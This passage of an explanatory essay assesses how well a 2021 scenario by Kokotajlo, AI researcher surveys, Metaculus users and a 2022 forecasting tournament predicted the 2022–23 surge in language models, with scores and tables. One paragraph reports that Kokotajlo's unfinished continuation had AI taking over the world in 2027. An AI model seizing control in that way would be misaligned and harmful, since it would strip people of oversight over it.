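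- that sales in 2023 would be high enough to repay training costs within about a year
- that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024
- that the largest training run in 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations

The first prediction has held up well. Collier notes that by the end of 2023 OpenAI's sales were running at more than $2 billion a year, when training a leading model cost more than $100 million. Repaying the cost of training is much easier than making a profit, since a company also has to pay its staff and run the model for its users, but few people in 2021 expected companies to do even that.

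The second is doubtful. Collier told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models in 2024, though they had also put more effort into efficiency. One review therefore lists the claim among the best predictions, while another lists it among the misses. On the third, a reader pointed out that the grader had compared the forecast with a model that used less than a tenth as much computing. The grader agreed that Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was a better comparison, at about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

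The two claims the grader thought furthest off were also about 2024. Kokotajlo had expected hype to fade because chatbots would already have reached most people who wanted one. He had also expected new factories to ease the shortage of computer chips. The grader found seven new chip factories between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

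### Kokotajlo's own review

Looking back with Collier in 2026, Kokotajlo was pleased with the story overall. He thought events had stayed closer to it than he had expected, and said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He was particularly happy with his prediction that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

He said he had basically been wrong about propaganda. In the story, governments and political campaigns use AI to manipulate public opinion on a huge scale, and by 2026 the internet has split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He thought some of this had happened, but far less than he had feared. He wasn't certain of this, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results.

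Kokotajlo also accepted that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. Collier suggested that people who expect rapid progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing out that he had not predicted widespread robots and had been doubtful about driverless cars.

But several developments came sooner than he had predicted. He had written that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, and he told Collier that the number was already in the billions. Google's PaLM reached half a trillion parameters in April 2022, a year early. Cicero, an AI program that played Diplomacy well against people, appeared in 2022, three years early, although Kokotajlo thought it had an unfair advantage because its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine.

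He was also wrong about how assistants would develop. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy until they could pursue goals, and then to sell assistants that played video games with their users. Companies instead trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research. He hadn't considered how much computing it takes to process game video, or how little revenue the feature would add.

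### How much the success proves

People single out Kokotajlo's story because it turned out well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. For example, the propaganda he predicted did not appear, and the American restrictions on chip exports came in 2022, not in 2024 as in his story. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, had just helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to advertise the earlier success.

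Kokotajlo's story may be a lucky success picked out afterwards, but very few people seem to have written such detailed stories in 2021, which weakens that explanation. He wrote it for a workshop on such stories. Grading the other workshop stories and his other predictions from the period in the same way would help show whether he was lucky.

Kokotajlo's score looks less remarkable beside that of the State of AI Report. He was fully right on 19 of 35 claims, or 54%, and the State of AI Report gave itself 53% for the predictions in its 2018 to 2024 editions. Kokotajlo was looking up to three years ahead and the report only one. The longer horizon made his task harder, but the report deliberately predicted unlikely events, while some of his claims were easy. Without agreed probabilities for each claim, nobody can say which record is better.

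A LessWrong commenter, Thane (2025), asked Kokotajlo whether he was unusually good at forecasting or had just been paying attention to the right technology when hardly anyone else was. Kokotajlo recalled, four years after the fact, that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had read the story in 2021 and thought it seemed about right. Those people were probably not typical of either company. But if he remembers correctly, a small group of insiders already expected something like the surge, and his main contribution was to write that expectation down and publish it.

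Another commenter replied that people make good forecasts by paying attention to the right things early and then making simple predictions. I think Kokotajlo deserves credit for his forecast of 2022 and 2023 whether it came from early attention or from skill at prediction. The difference matters more for his later forecasts, because he loses the advantage of early attention once everyone else is watching too.

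The story also stops before its most extreme part. Kokotajlo later explained that in the continuation, which he never finished, he had expected AI to take over the world in 2027 and technology to be completely transformed by about 2029. Many readers who thought such things were decades away had apparently found the published part reasonable without noticing where it was heading. The story's accuracy up to 2024 is some evidence that he understood how language models were developing, but much weaker evidence about a takeover, which depends on several further steps that had not happened by then. Kokotajlo told Collier that the effect of his record on people's view of *AI 2027* should be "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

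### Comparing the two forecasts

Kokotajlo and Hypermind's paid forecasters were answering different questions, so their results don show that he was the better forecaster. Hypermind's forecasters had to give a range for a specific test score on a specific date. Kokotajlo wrote that GPT-3 would be obsolete in 2022, which would have been true whether the best MMLU score that June was 57% or 68%. If he had predicted a MATH score for June 2022, he might well have missed by as much as they did.

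Kokotajlo was also often too cautious in the claims about AI's abilities that can be checked against a date or a number, and the 2025 grader had the same impression. Placing events one to three years late matters little in a scenario that gets their order right, but forecasters on Hypermind underestimated nine months of progress by so much that the result fell far outside their expected range.

The contest is better evidence than the scenario of what a group of people believed, because Steinhardt chose the tests in advance, dozens of people answered, and the wrong forecasts are on record along with the right ones. But it covers only one of the four parts of the surge. Nobody asked Hypermind's forecasters whether chatbots would become popular or whether investors would rush into generative AI, so a forecaster who was badly wrong about MATH could still have anticipated ChatGPT.

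## What AI researchers expected in the summer of 2022

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey almost word for word. It ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, closing just under four months before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3 was already two years old, PaLM and DALL-E 2 had appeared in April, and Google published Minerva while the survey was open. Even so, the median respondent thought AI would not have an even chance of writing a good school essay until 2025, or of giving good answers to questions with no settled answer until 2032.

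Alexander, who had admired the 2016 forecasts, graded the new ones in June 2023 and found them very bad. He was right that the researchers didn't foresee what was about to happen, but some of his figures exaggerate how far off the forecasts were.

### A nearly identical survey

The survey team randomly split the researchers who had published at the same two machine-learning conferences in 2021 with another group running its own survey. The team emailed everyone in its share whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. Of these, 738 (17%) replied, some without finishing. By Alexander's count, only 45 had also answered in 2016, so the two surveys mostly reached different people from the same field.

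The questionnaire took about 15 minutes. The team kept the same definition of a feasible task and again asked some respondents for years and others for probabilities. It also kept the same 32 tasks, so it still asked nothing about a general chatbot, making pictures from captions or how many people would use either.

When the team announced its results, a researcher who had worked on the 2019 survey noticed that the questionnaire carried the logo of MIRI, an institute known for its warnings about AI, and asked whether the logo had affected who took part. Stein-Perlman (2022) replied in *2022 AI expert survey results* that the team had no data on this. If the logo did attract people who were already worried about powerful AI, they would probably have expected faster progress than their colleagues, so the logo can't explain why the forecasts were too slow.

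### Little change on human-level AI

The combined forecast gave human-level AI, defined as in 2016, an even chance of arriving by 2059, two years earlier than the previous forecast of 2061. AI Impacts described this as about eight years shorter because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the two forecasts. The 2059 date became 2060 when the team later cleaned the data slightly differently.

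Researchers moved other dates later. In 2016 they gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do every task by 2025, and in 2022 they gave it the same chance by 2029, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). They moved the date for a 50% chance of automating every occupation from 2138 to 2164.

The answers still depended heavily on how the question was worded. Stein-Perlman reported that respondents asked for a number of years put an even chance of human-level AI 29 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 46 years away. This 17-year gap is far larger than the change since 2016.

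The team also asked respondents whether progress in their own research area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the share choosing the second half, meaning that progress had sped up, fell from 67% in 2016 to 56% in 2022, while the share choosing the first half rose from 10% to 18%. This is a rough measure, because people were comparing two parts of their own careers, some of them short.

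### Forecasts for individual tasks

AI Impacts released its data, but its summary of the results gave no medians for the 32 tasks, so the medians here come from Alexander. They appear to cover only the respondents who were asked to give years, since he used that group's answers for the 2016 survey. Asking for years tends to produce earlier dates, so the medians for all respondents were probably even later.

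The table lists the nine tasks that he thought AI had managed by June 2023. The last column gives the verdicts of Levermore (2023), who had judged the same tasks four months earlier.

| Task | Even chance by (2022 survey) | First achieved, according to Alexander | Achieved by February 2023, according to Levermore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2025 | 2023 | No |
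| Write simple Python code | 2025 | 2021 | Yes |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2026–2027 | 2022 | Yes |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2027 | 2022 | Yes |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2032 | 2022 | Yes |
| Explain a game-playing machine's moves to a layperson | 2031 | 2022 | Yes |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 2027 | 2022 | Yes |
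| Group pictures of unfamiliar kinds of object | 2025 | 2021 | Yes |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2027 | 2019 | Yes |

Sixteen of the 32 medians were exactly five years, and another six were exactly ten. In 2016, the most common median was ten years. The researchers seem to have halved their standard guess for a task that sounds difficult but possible, which suggests they thought AI was getting closer to these abilities.

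But six years had passed, so a shorter wait could still mean a later date. For the essay, the expected wait fell from seven years to three, while the date moved from 2023 to 2025. By Alexander's figures, 27 of the 32 dates moved later, and the median change across all the tasks was three years. The survey team, Grace and colleagues, combined both wordings for 18 of the tasks and got a closely similar result, with 15 dates moving later and three earlier.

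The researchers had evidently noticed that AI was getting better at writing and mathematics, because they did move some dates in those fields much earlier. They now expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition by 2027 instead of 2051, to write a best-selling novel by 2032 instead of 2046, and to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2037 instead of 2066. The date for Python code moved only a year earlier. Google announced Minerva's result on MATH in the third week of the survey, but there is no evidence of how many respondents knew about it. Even the new date for theorems now looks too late.

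### Nine early and none late

Alexander graded the survey's forecasts in June 2023 and found that nine tasks had come earlier than the median forecast and none had come later. No task could have been late by then, because the earliest median was 2024, for beating the best players at Angry Birds. Half of the medians fall in 2027, so a full grading is still impossible in December 2026.

His count of nine may be too low. In his table for the 2016 survey, he lists AI as having transcribed speech as well as a typical person in 2022, and as having turned a video of a scene into one from another angle in 2021. In his table for the 2022 survey, he lists neither as achieved, and he doesn't explain the change. Levermore counted both as achieved. The 2022 respondents expected both in 2027, so counting these two tasks would bring the number of early tasks to eleven.

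Alexander also reports that eight of the nine tasks fell outside the researchers' range, meaning AI managed them before the date by which the researchers gave it a 10% chance of doing so. If the forecasts were well calibrated, this should happen to about one task in ten, or roughly three of the 32. If the tasks were also independent, eight or more would come that early only about 1% of the time.

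However, AI had already done three of the nine before the survey began. Of the other 29 tasks, AI had done at least five by June 2023, ahead of their 10% dates. Even if the tasks were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would have a result like this about one time in six. The tasks weren't independent, since ChatGPT accounts for most of the five. This is much weaker evidence that the researchers were overconfident, although AI may have done other tasks before their 10% dates since then.

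The researchers were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where zero would mean that their ranking was no use. In his table, the researchers expected an average wait of 5.3 years for the nine tasks AI had done and 6.4 years for the 23 it had not. This gives a similar correlation, about 0.18, between a task's expected wait and whether AI had done it.

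The respondents had hardly ranked the tasks, with half tied at exactly five years, so the correlation was unlikely to be high. They expected AI to achieve the Angry Birds task first, but it had still not done so when Alexander wrote.

### Future dates for things AI had already done

In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading poker players, including a winner of the World Series of Poker. Alexander and the others who graded the survey's milestones agreed that this met the survey's standard. In 2022, the median researcher gave AI an even chance of playing that well by 2027. The researchers also gave 2025 as the date for writing simple Python code and for grouping pictures of unfamiliar objects. Alexander thinks AI first did both in 2021.

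The survey team had kept every task from 2016, including any that AI had since done, so that the surveys would match. Alexander wondered whether this was an unfair trick question. Respondents who saw a task that AI had already done might have decided that they had misunderstood it. They could answer zero years, and a few did, but asking "How many years until" a task is feasible implies that it isn't yet.

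AI Impacts may have added to the confusion by leaving old background notes in the questionnaire. According to one note in the 2022 version, neural networks "currently" often needed hundreds of examples to learn to classify objects. Another cited a 2016 paper on joining large Lego bricks as context for the Lego task. Respondents who assumed the notes were up to date might have concluded that little had changed. But the three finished tasks had no such notes, so the notes would explain only a small part of the confusion.

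For poker, ignorance seems a better explanation. The team assigned tasks at random, so a specialist in medical images might have had to guess about card games. A researcher who hadn't heard of Pluribus had failed to keep up with another field, which is different from misjudging the future of one's own.

The respondents' answers on the Python task are easier to defend, because AI had not yet done the task on the stricter reading, which rules out models trained on published sorting programs.

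The respondents who gave probabilities had to state the chance that AI would be able to play such good poker within ten years. "100%" is a natural answer to that question even if AI can do it already, so if they also gave low figures, the problem was probably ignorance and not the awkwardness of the other question. Alexander does not report their answers.

### The tasks that ChatGPT did

As another test, he looked at five tasks that AI had not yet done when the researchers answered, so nobody could have taken them for trick questions. He and his fellow graders judged that ChatGPT had since done all five. His dates suggest that these were the three kinds of question-answering, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and sorting long lists. The median researcher expected AI to need between four and a half and ten years to do them, compared with three to five years for the three tasks it had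 already done.

The excuse is not the whole explanation, because the researchers did not do much better on the ChatGPT tasks. Alexander says the right answer for those tasks was about three months. By the survey's definition it was zero, because in the summer, anything OpenAI would release in November must already have been feasible within a year. Few respondents could have known how far OpenAI had got, though, because it had not yet shown the chatbot to the public.

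Some of the five successes are open to dispute. For both kinds of factual question, the AI Impacts questionnaire required AI to find the answer on the internet to "any" question that people could easily look up, and to answer better than an expert with internet access. The original ChatGPT could not search the web and sometimes gave wrong answers. A strict grader could date these two milestones months or years later, closer to the researchers' dates of 2026 and 2027.

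The sorting task is also doubtful, because a system had to learn to sort long lists "without being given the form of the solution", and the published code used to train language models contains the solution many times. The case that ChatGPT could explain game moves is stronger, but the milestone covers every computer game that a machine can play well, and nobody had tested more than a few.

The researchers' forecast for questions with no settled answer, the task closest to what people soon used chatbots for, is the hardest to defend. The questionnaire's examples included "Is the thylacine extinct?" and "How safe is seeing a chiropractor?" AI only had to give good answers, not beat an expert or search the web. ChatGPT could do this in its first week, only months after the median researcher had said AI would need ten more years to have an even chance. Respondents in 2016 had also said ten years,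 so the expected wait had not shortened in six years.

The error in the essay forecast was much smaller. The researchers gave a date three years away, which was off by two years according to Alexander's dating. Anyone who believed the forecast in August 2022 would have expected schools to face machine-written essays soon. The same team ran a new survey a year later, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were in use, and the forecast dates were earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks.

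### What language researchers thought about scaling

Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey worked on machine learning in general. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers can handle human language. It asked respondents for their opinions on the field's main controversies and for guesses about how others would answer, so the guesses can be compared with the opinions respondents actually held.

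The respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues thought that scaling would solve real-world problems. They also overestimated how many thought benchmarks were useful. They underestimated how many valued linguistic structure, such as grammar, and inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that designers build into a model to guide what it learns.

Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether language models understand language, and on whether solving the field's problems would require linguistic structure and inductive bias. PaLM had been public for only a month or two, and researchers who specialised in language still disagreed about whether the approach behind it was enough.

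None of this is a forecast with a date, so ChatGPT could not prove either side wrong. A researcher could have expected an excellent chatbot by the end of the year and still doubted that scaling would solve every important problem.

The results bear on Steinhardt's impression that most of his colleagues expected less progress than the forecasters in his contest. Michael and colleagues show that such impressions can be badly wrong, but in this field researchers overestimated how keen their peers were on scaling.

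The machine-learning researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed that summer thought that computing power had mattered to AI's past progress. Their median estimate was that AI would have made 60% less progress over a past period if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20. They thought that halving either the effort put into training data or the progress in algorithms would have reduced AI's progress by 50%, and that halving the number of researchers would have reduced it by only 25%. Respondents may have misread these questions, because when AI Impacts repeated them in 2023, it received suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%. If the answers are taken at face value, researchers regarded cheaper computing as a major cause of AI's progress but still expected to wait years for abilities that arrived within months.

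## What forecasting platforms and tournaments predicted in 2022

In spring 2022, more than half a year before ChatGPT, users of the forecasting website Metaculus moved their predicted date for the first general AI several years earlier, mainly because of Google's PaLM. They also came close when predicting the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks as of June 2023. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in summer 2022 had hardly changed their predicted date for human-level AI since 2016.

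The superforecasters in a tournament held from June to October 2022 did much worse on AI than some other experienced forecasters. They gave less than a 10% chance to the MATH and MMLU scores that models later reached.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can register on Metaculus. Users give a probability for a yes-or-no question, or draw a probability curve for a date or a number, and can change their answer until the question closes. The site then awards or deducts points based on how well they did compared with other users.

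Metaculus combines users' forecasts in two ways, according to its 2023 review of its record on AI. The "Community Prediction" is a median in which recent forecasts count for more. The "Metaculus Prediction" gives extra weight to users who have been accurate before, then moves the result further from 50%.

Forecasters call that last step extremising. Suppose three people each have a different piece of evidence that something will happen, and each says 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with all three pieces of evidence would be more confident. One simple correction is to square the odds. A 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or about 84%. If all three people had read the same article, though, the correction would make the forecast overconfident.

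The date the site displays for the first general AI is the Community Prediction, which gives as much weight to a user with a poor record as to one of the best forecasters.

### The date for a first general AI

The date comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, which opened on 18 January 2020. To qualify, a single system has to interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, explain its choices and pass the SAT, an American university entrance test. It also has to pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to a machine and a person and try to tell which is which.

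A harder version of the question requires an AI to give expert-level answers on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both versions are easier to meet than the AI Impacts surveys' definition of human-level AI, which requires beating people at every task. The table shows how the median forecast for the easier version changed.

| When users forecast | Even chance by |
|---|---|
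| Early 2020 | 2055 |
| Summer 2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| April 2022, after PaLM | 2036 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 |
| 24 March 2023, after GPT-4 | Mid-2025 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 |

Users cut more than 20 years from the forecast date in response to GPT-3, then added back about 15. Alexander saw almost no reason for the reversal, though users may have been disappointed that no GPT-4 had appeared. In October 2021, the date was only eight years earlier than the original one.

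Most of the users who commented on the date's fall in April 2022 attributed it to PaLM. The model used much the same technology as GPT-3 with more computing power, and it performed about as well as the scaling laws implied. The user TryingToPredictFuture concluded that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically, with "no performance ceiling in sight". Another said the results had been predictable but "they still remove uncertainty". In May, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, and the date kept falling.

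TemetNosce, one of the site's hundred best forecasters, questioned the change, writing that the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field beforehand". On that view, PaLM added little new information, and users were correcting a mistake they should have noticed earlier.

Kokotajlo, who had recently joined OpenAI, gave a similar account of his own forecast. He returned to the question in April and May after about two years away. He said he changed his mind mostly because he "sat down and tried to build models", and that striking events often lead people to do this.

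Some of the movement may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. In about a month that spring, the number of people who had forecast on the question rose from 284 to 354. If people who already expected AI soon were more likely to join after reading about PaLM, the median would have fallen even if no existing forecaster had updated. The extra weight on recent forecasts would have made the fall larger.

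The median forecast date for weak AGI changed by a large amount relative to the time remaining, although Alexander says that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 affected it very much. The change looks small on a chart covering several decades. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median on 31 October 2022 as 2028, more than five years away. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that it was only a little over two years away ten days after GPT-4's release. The median for the harder question moved from 2040 to about 2033 over the same five months.

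In July 2025, roughly the arrival date forecast in March 2023, the question was still open and the median forecast was May 2027. The forecast of 2028 made just before ChatGPT's release was closer to that date than the one made just after GPT-4's. Users seem to have overreacted in early 2023, much as they had after GPT-3.

The drop in the forecast date in spring 2022 is still some evidence of foresight. Metaculus users saw PaLM as a reason to expect much faster progress months before most people had heard of a language model. But they were predicting when a machine would pass a Turing test, and a date of 2028 didn't imply that a chatbot would take off in 2022. The date had also been almost as early in 2020, before users moved it later.

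### Metaculus' record on AI questions

It is too early to judge Metaculus's forecasts for the 2030s and 2040s, but many of its short-range questions have resolved. The forecaster Vasco Grilo compared Metaculus's forecasts on those short-range questions with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that ignores what a question is about. If s of the n earlier questions in a category resolved "yes", the rule gives the next one a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of resolving "yes". For example, if three of eight earlier questions resolved "yes", the chance is 4/10, or 40%.

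According to Alexander, Grilo found that Metaculus beat the rule by 1.25 points on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, but by only 0.88 points on the 56 about AI. Alexander calls the improvement on AI about half as big, though 0.88 is 70% of 1.25.

The gap is wider on the Brier score. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, Grilo's write-up, gives these figures for the Community Prediction (lower is better):

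| Questions | Metaculus users | Laplace's rule | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.127 | 0.247 | 0.120 |
| AI | 0.210 | 0.248 | 0.038 |

On this measure, users' advantage over the simple rule was less than a third as large for AI questions as for questions in general. Alexander notes that this doesn't prove AI is unusually hard to forecast. The site may have chosen harder questions about AI than about other subjects, or its users may know less about AI.

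Grilo and Metaculus staff disagreed about how bad the site's record on AI was. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, published in March 2023, Grilo noted that the site's track-record page gave a Brier score of 0.237 for AI. Grilo called this close to random, because answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The staff replied that the figure covered only some of the AI questions. They counted 64, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the weighted Metaculus Prediction 0.182.

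They also argued that 0.207 could be a good score. Even a forecaster who knows an event's true chance exactly will score worse than that on average if the chance is between about 30% and 70%. When the staff simulated the 64 questions assuming the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore compatible with excellent forecasts of uncertain events, but also with mediocre forecasts. The staff had an obvious interest in the first explanation, and 64 questions are too few to tell the two apart.

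Users did better on 88 AI questions about numbers and dates. Metaculus scored these by treating each one as a long series of yes-or-no questions of the form "Will the result be below x?" and averaging the Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who spread their probability evenly over the permitted range. That baseline is easy to beat, since the range often includes values that nobody expects. The weighted forecast did slightly worse here, at 0.103, so favouring users with good records didn't always help.

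All these scores are also averages over the whole time a question was open. They include forecasts from the final weeks, when the answer may have been nearly certain, so they overstate how accurately forecasters predict events a year or two ahead.

In an earlier review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, the forecaster Charles Dillon looked for a consistent bias across 259 AI questions and found weak evidence that users had expected more progress than occurred. If that is right, Metaculus users were not generally slow to expect advances in AI, and some may have moved their forecasts later in 2021 because earlier hopes had not come true.

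### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast the risk of disaster from AI, nuclear war, climate change and disease, and answered many shorter-term questions. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

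Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, while other accounts swap the two numbers. The small number of AI specialists among the experts matters more for the AI forecasts. Between 32 and 34 superforecasters gave a date for advanced AI, but only nine AI specialists did. Five specialists answered another question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that general AI existed.

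The experts were not typical of their fields either. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes the dangers of powerful AI unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may have expected faster progress in AI than most of their colleagues did.

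The tournament had four stages. People first made their own forecasts, typically in July. They then discussed the questions in writing with a team, and each team summarised its main arguments. Everyone could revise their forecasts until 31 October.

Paying people for accuracy is easy when the answer will arrive in two years, but not when it will arrive in 2100. For long-range questions the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. If everyone else is trying to find the right answer, a person's best guess at what they will say should be close to that person's own honest estimate. But this method gives no extra reward to someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. The organisers also gave prizes for well-argued explanations and bonuses to people whose arguments persuaded others.

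After four months, neither side's arguments had materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people, whose notes were hasty and hard to read. Another complained of answers that gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third said the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster although they lacked the track record. These are anecdotes, and other participants remembered good discussions, but the complaints suggest that the label "superforecaster" covered people of varying skill and effort.

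The superforecasters and the experts disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many expert fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews and learn a particular Atari game quickly.

Hadshar judges this milestone to be between Metaculus' two questions in difficulty. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the easier question and 2040 for the harder one. The superforecasters' date was therefore at least twenty years later than the date Metaculus users would probably have given for this milestone.

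A survey after the tournament suggests that many participants had no settled view. About 26% of the superforecasters gave general AI at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years (by 2072). Researchers' answers to AI Impacts had also depended heavily on the form of the question.

### The 2025 scoring

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test that uses long passages.

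| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Presumably each figure is the chance that the group gave to a result at least as good as the real one. If so, a well-calibrated group's figures should average about 50% over many questions, since it would be too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic. Over four independent questions, its average would be as low as the experts' 24.6% about 4% of the time, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about 0.1% of the time. The questions weren't independent, so bad luck is a more plausible explanation than these percentages suggest, though much more so for the experts than for the superforecasters.

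Participants had more information than the contestants of 2021, because Minerva's and Chinchilla's scores were already public when final forecasts were submitted. But the tournament's questions about those tests concerned 2024 and 2030, so the forecasts show how well people foresaw the progress that followed ChatGPT and aren't direct evidence of whether anyone expected its release.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

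The experts were more optimistic about technology than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI and climate experts were different people, because the institute compared superforecasters with specialists in each subject. Even so, a group that expects rapid progress in every technology will look perceptive about AI when AI advances quickly, even if it understands AI no better than other groups.

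The institute also put the questions to a sample of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. If scores followed a bell curve, about 97% of participants would have done better. These scores are better evidence about the public's forecasting than the opinion polls from before ChatGPT, because the questions had definite answers. But the questions covered weapons and energy as well as AI, so the scores don't show how far the public underestimated language models.

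Individual participants, including the superforecasters, failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The MATH question was about neither, and extrapolating from past scores would not have predicted Minerva's result. A rule can therefore come out ahead over 38 questions and still be wrong on the few that mattered most for the surge.

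### Money and users

The organisers also asked how much the computing for the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median for 2024 as $35 million, with spending then doubling every 8.4 years up to 2050. If growth were steady, spending would reach about $57 million in 2030.

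The experts' median forecast for spending in 2024 was $60 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports that they expected spending to grow by between 5.7% and 19.5% a year after that, which implies between $84 million and $175 million in 2030.

Spending on training runs exceeded the superforecasters' forecast almost at once. In 2023 the research group Epoch estimated that the most expensive training run so far had cost about $60 million, and that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. That run probably produced GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. If so, the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it, though OpenAI had not yet announced the model.

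At the growth rate the superforecasters predicted, spending would have reached $100 million in about 2037. Collier says leading models had passed that level by the end of 2023. Many participants had estimated the current cost and added a modest amount.

These forecasts are the closest the tournament came to predicting the investment boom. Metaculus's AI topics include lab funding and AI adoption. But neither Metaculus nor the tournament's organisers highlighted any forecast of how many people would use a chatbot when they described their records. Their published scores therefore concern what models could do and what they cost, and do not show whether experienced forecasters expected a mass-market product.

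### Steinhardt's comparison in 2023

Steinhardt decided to make his own forecasts because Hypermind's forecasters had done so badly in the 2021 contest. On 17 July 2022 he published forecasts of the best scores on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023. After the deadline, he compared them with Metaculus forecasts from 17 July 2022 and with forecasts from a new Hypermind round that closed on 14 August 2022.

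The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of GPT-4. The table compares the three sets of forecasts.

| Forecaster | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | Slightly too high | Somewhat too low |
| Metaculus | Similar, but a little higher | Similar, but a little higher and so closer |
| Hypermind | Result inside a fairly narrow range | Result far above the range |

Steinhardt had given a 41% chance that the MATH score would be lower than it was and a 66% chance that the MMLU score would be, so neither result should have surprised him much. He thought Metaculus had done slightly better than him, because his larger error was on MMLU. Hypermind had the best forecast for MATH, but its MMLU forecast was so poor that he ranked it last. He had warned in 2022 that Hypermind's median of 72.5% looked too low, since combining the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla should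 already give about 74%.

He couldn't score the tournament directly because it had no questions about 2023. Instead, he used Metaculus users' August 2023 predictions for 2024, made with nearly a year's more information, to estimate how likely the result was to exceed the score that each group had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

| Group | Chance of exceeding that score on MATH | On MMLU |
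|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| Tournament AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No comparison |

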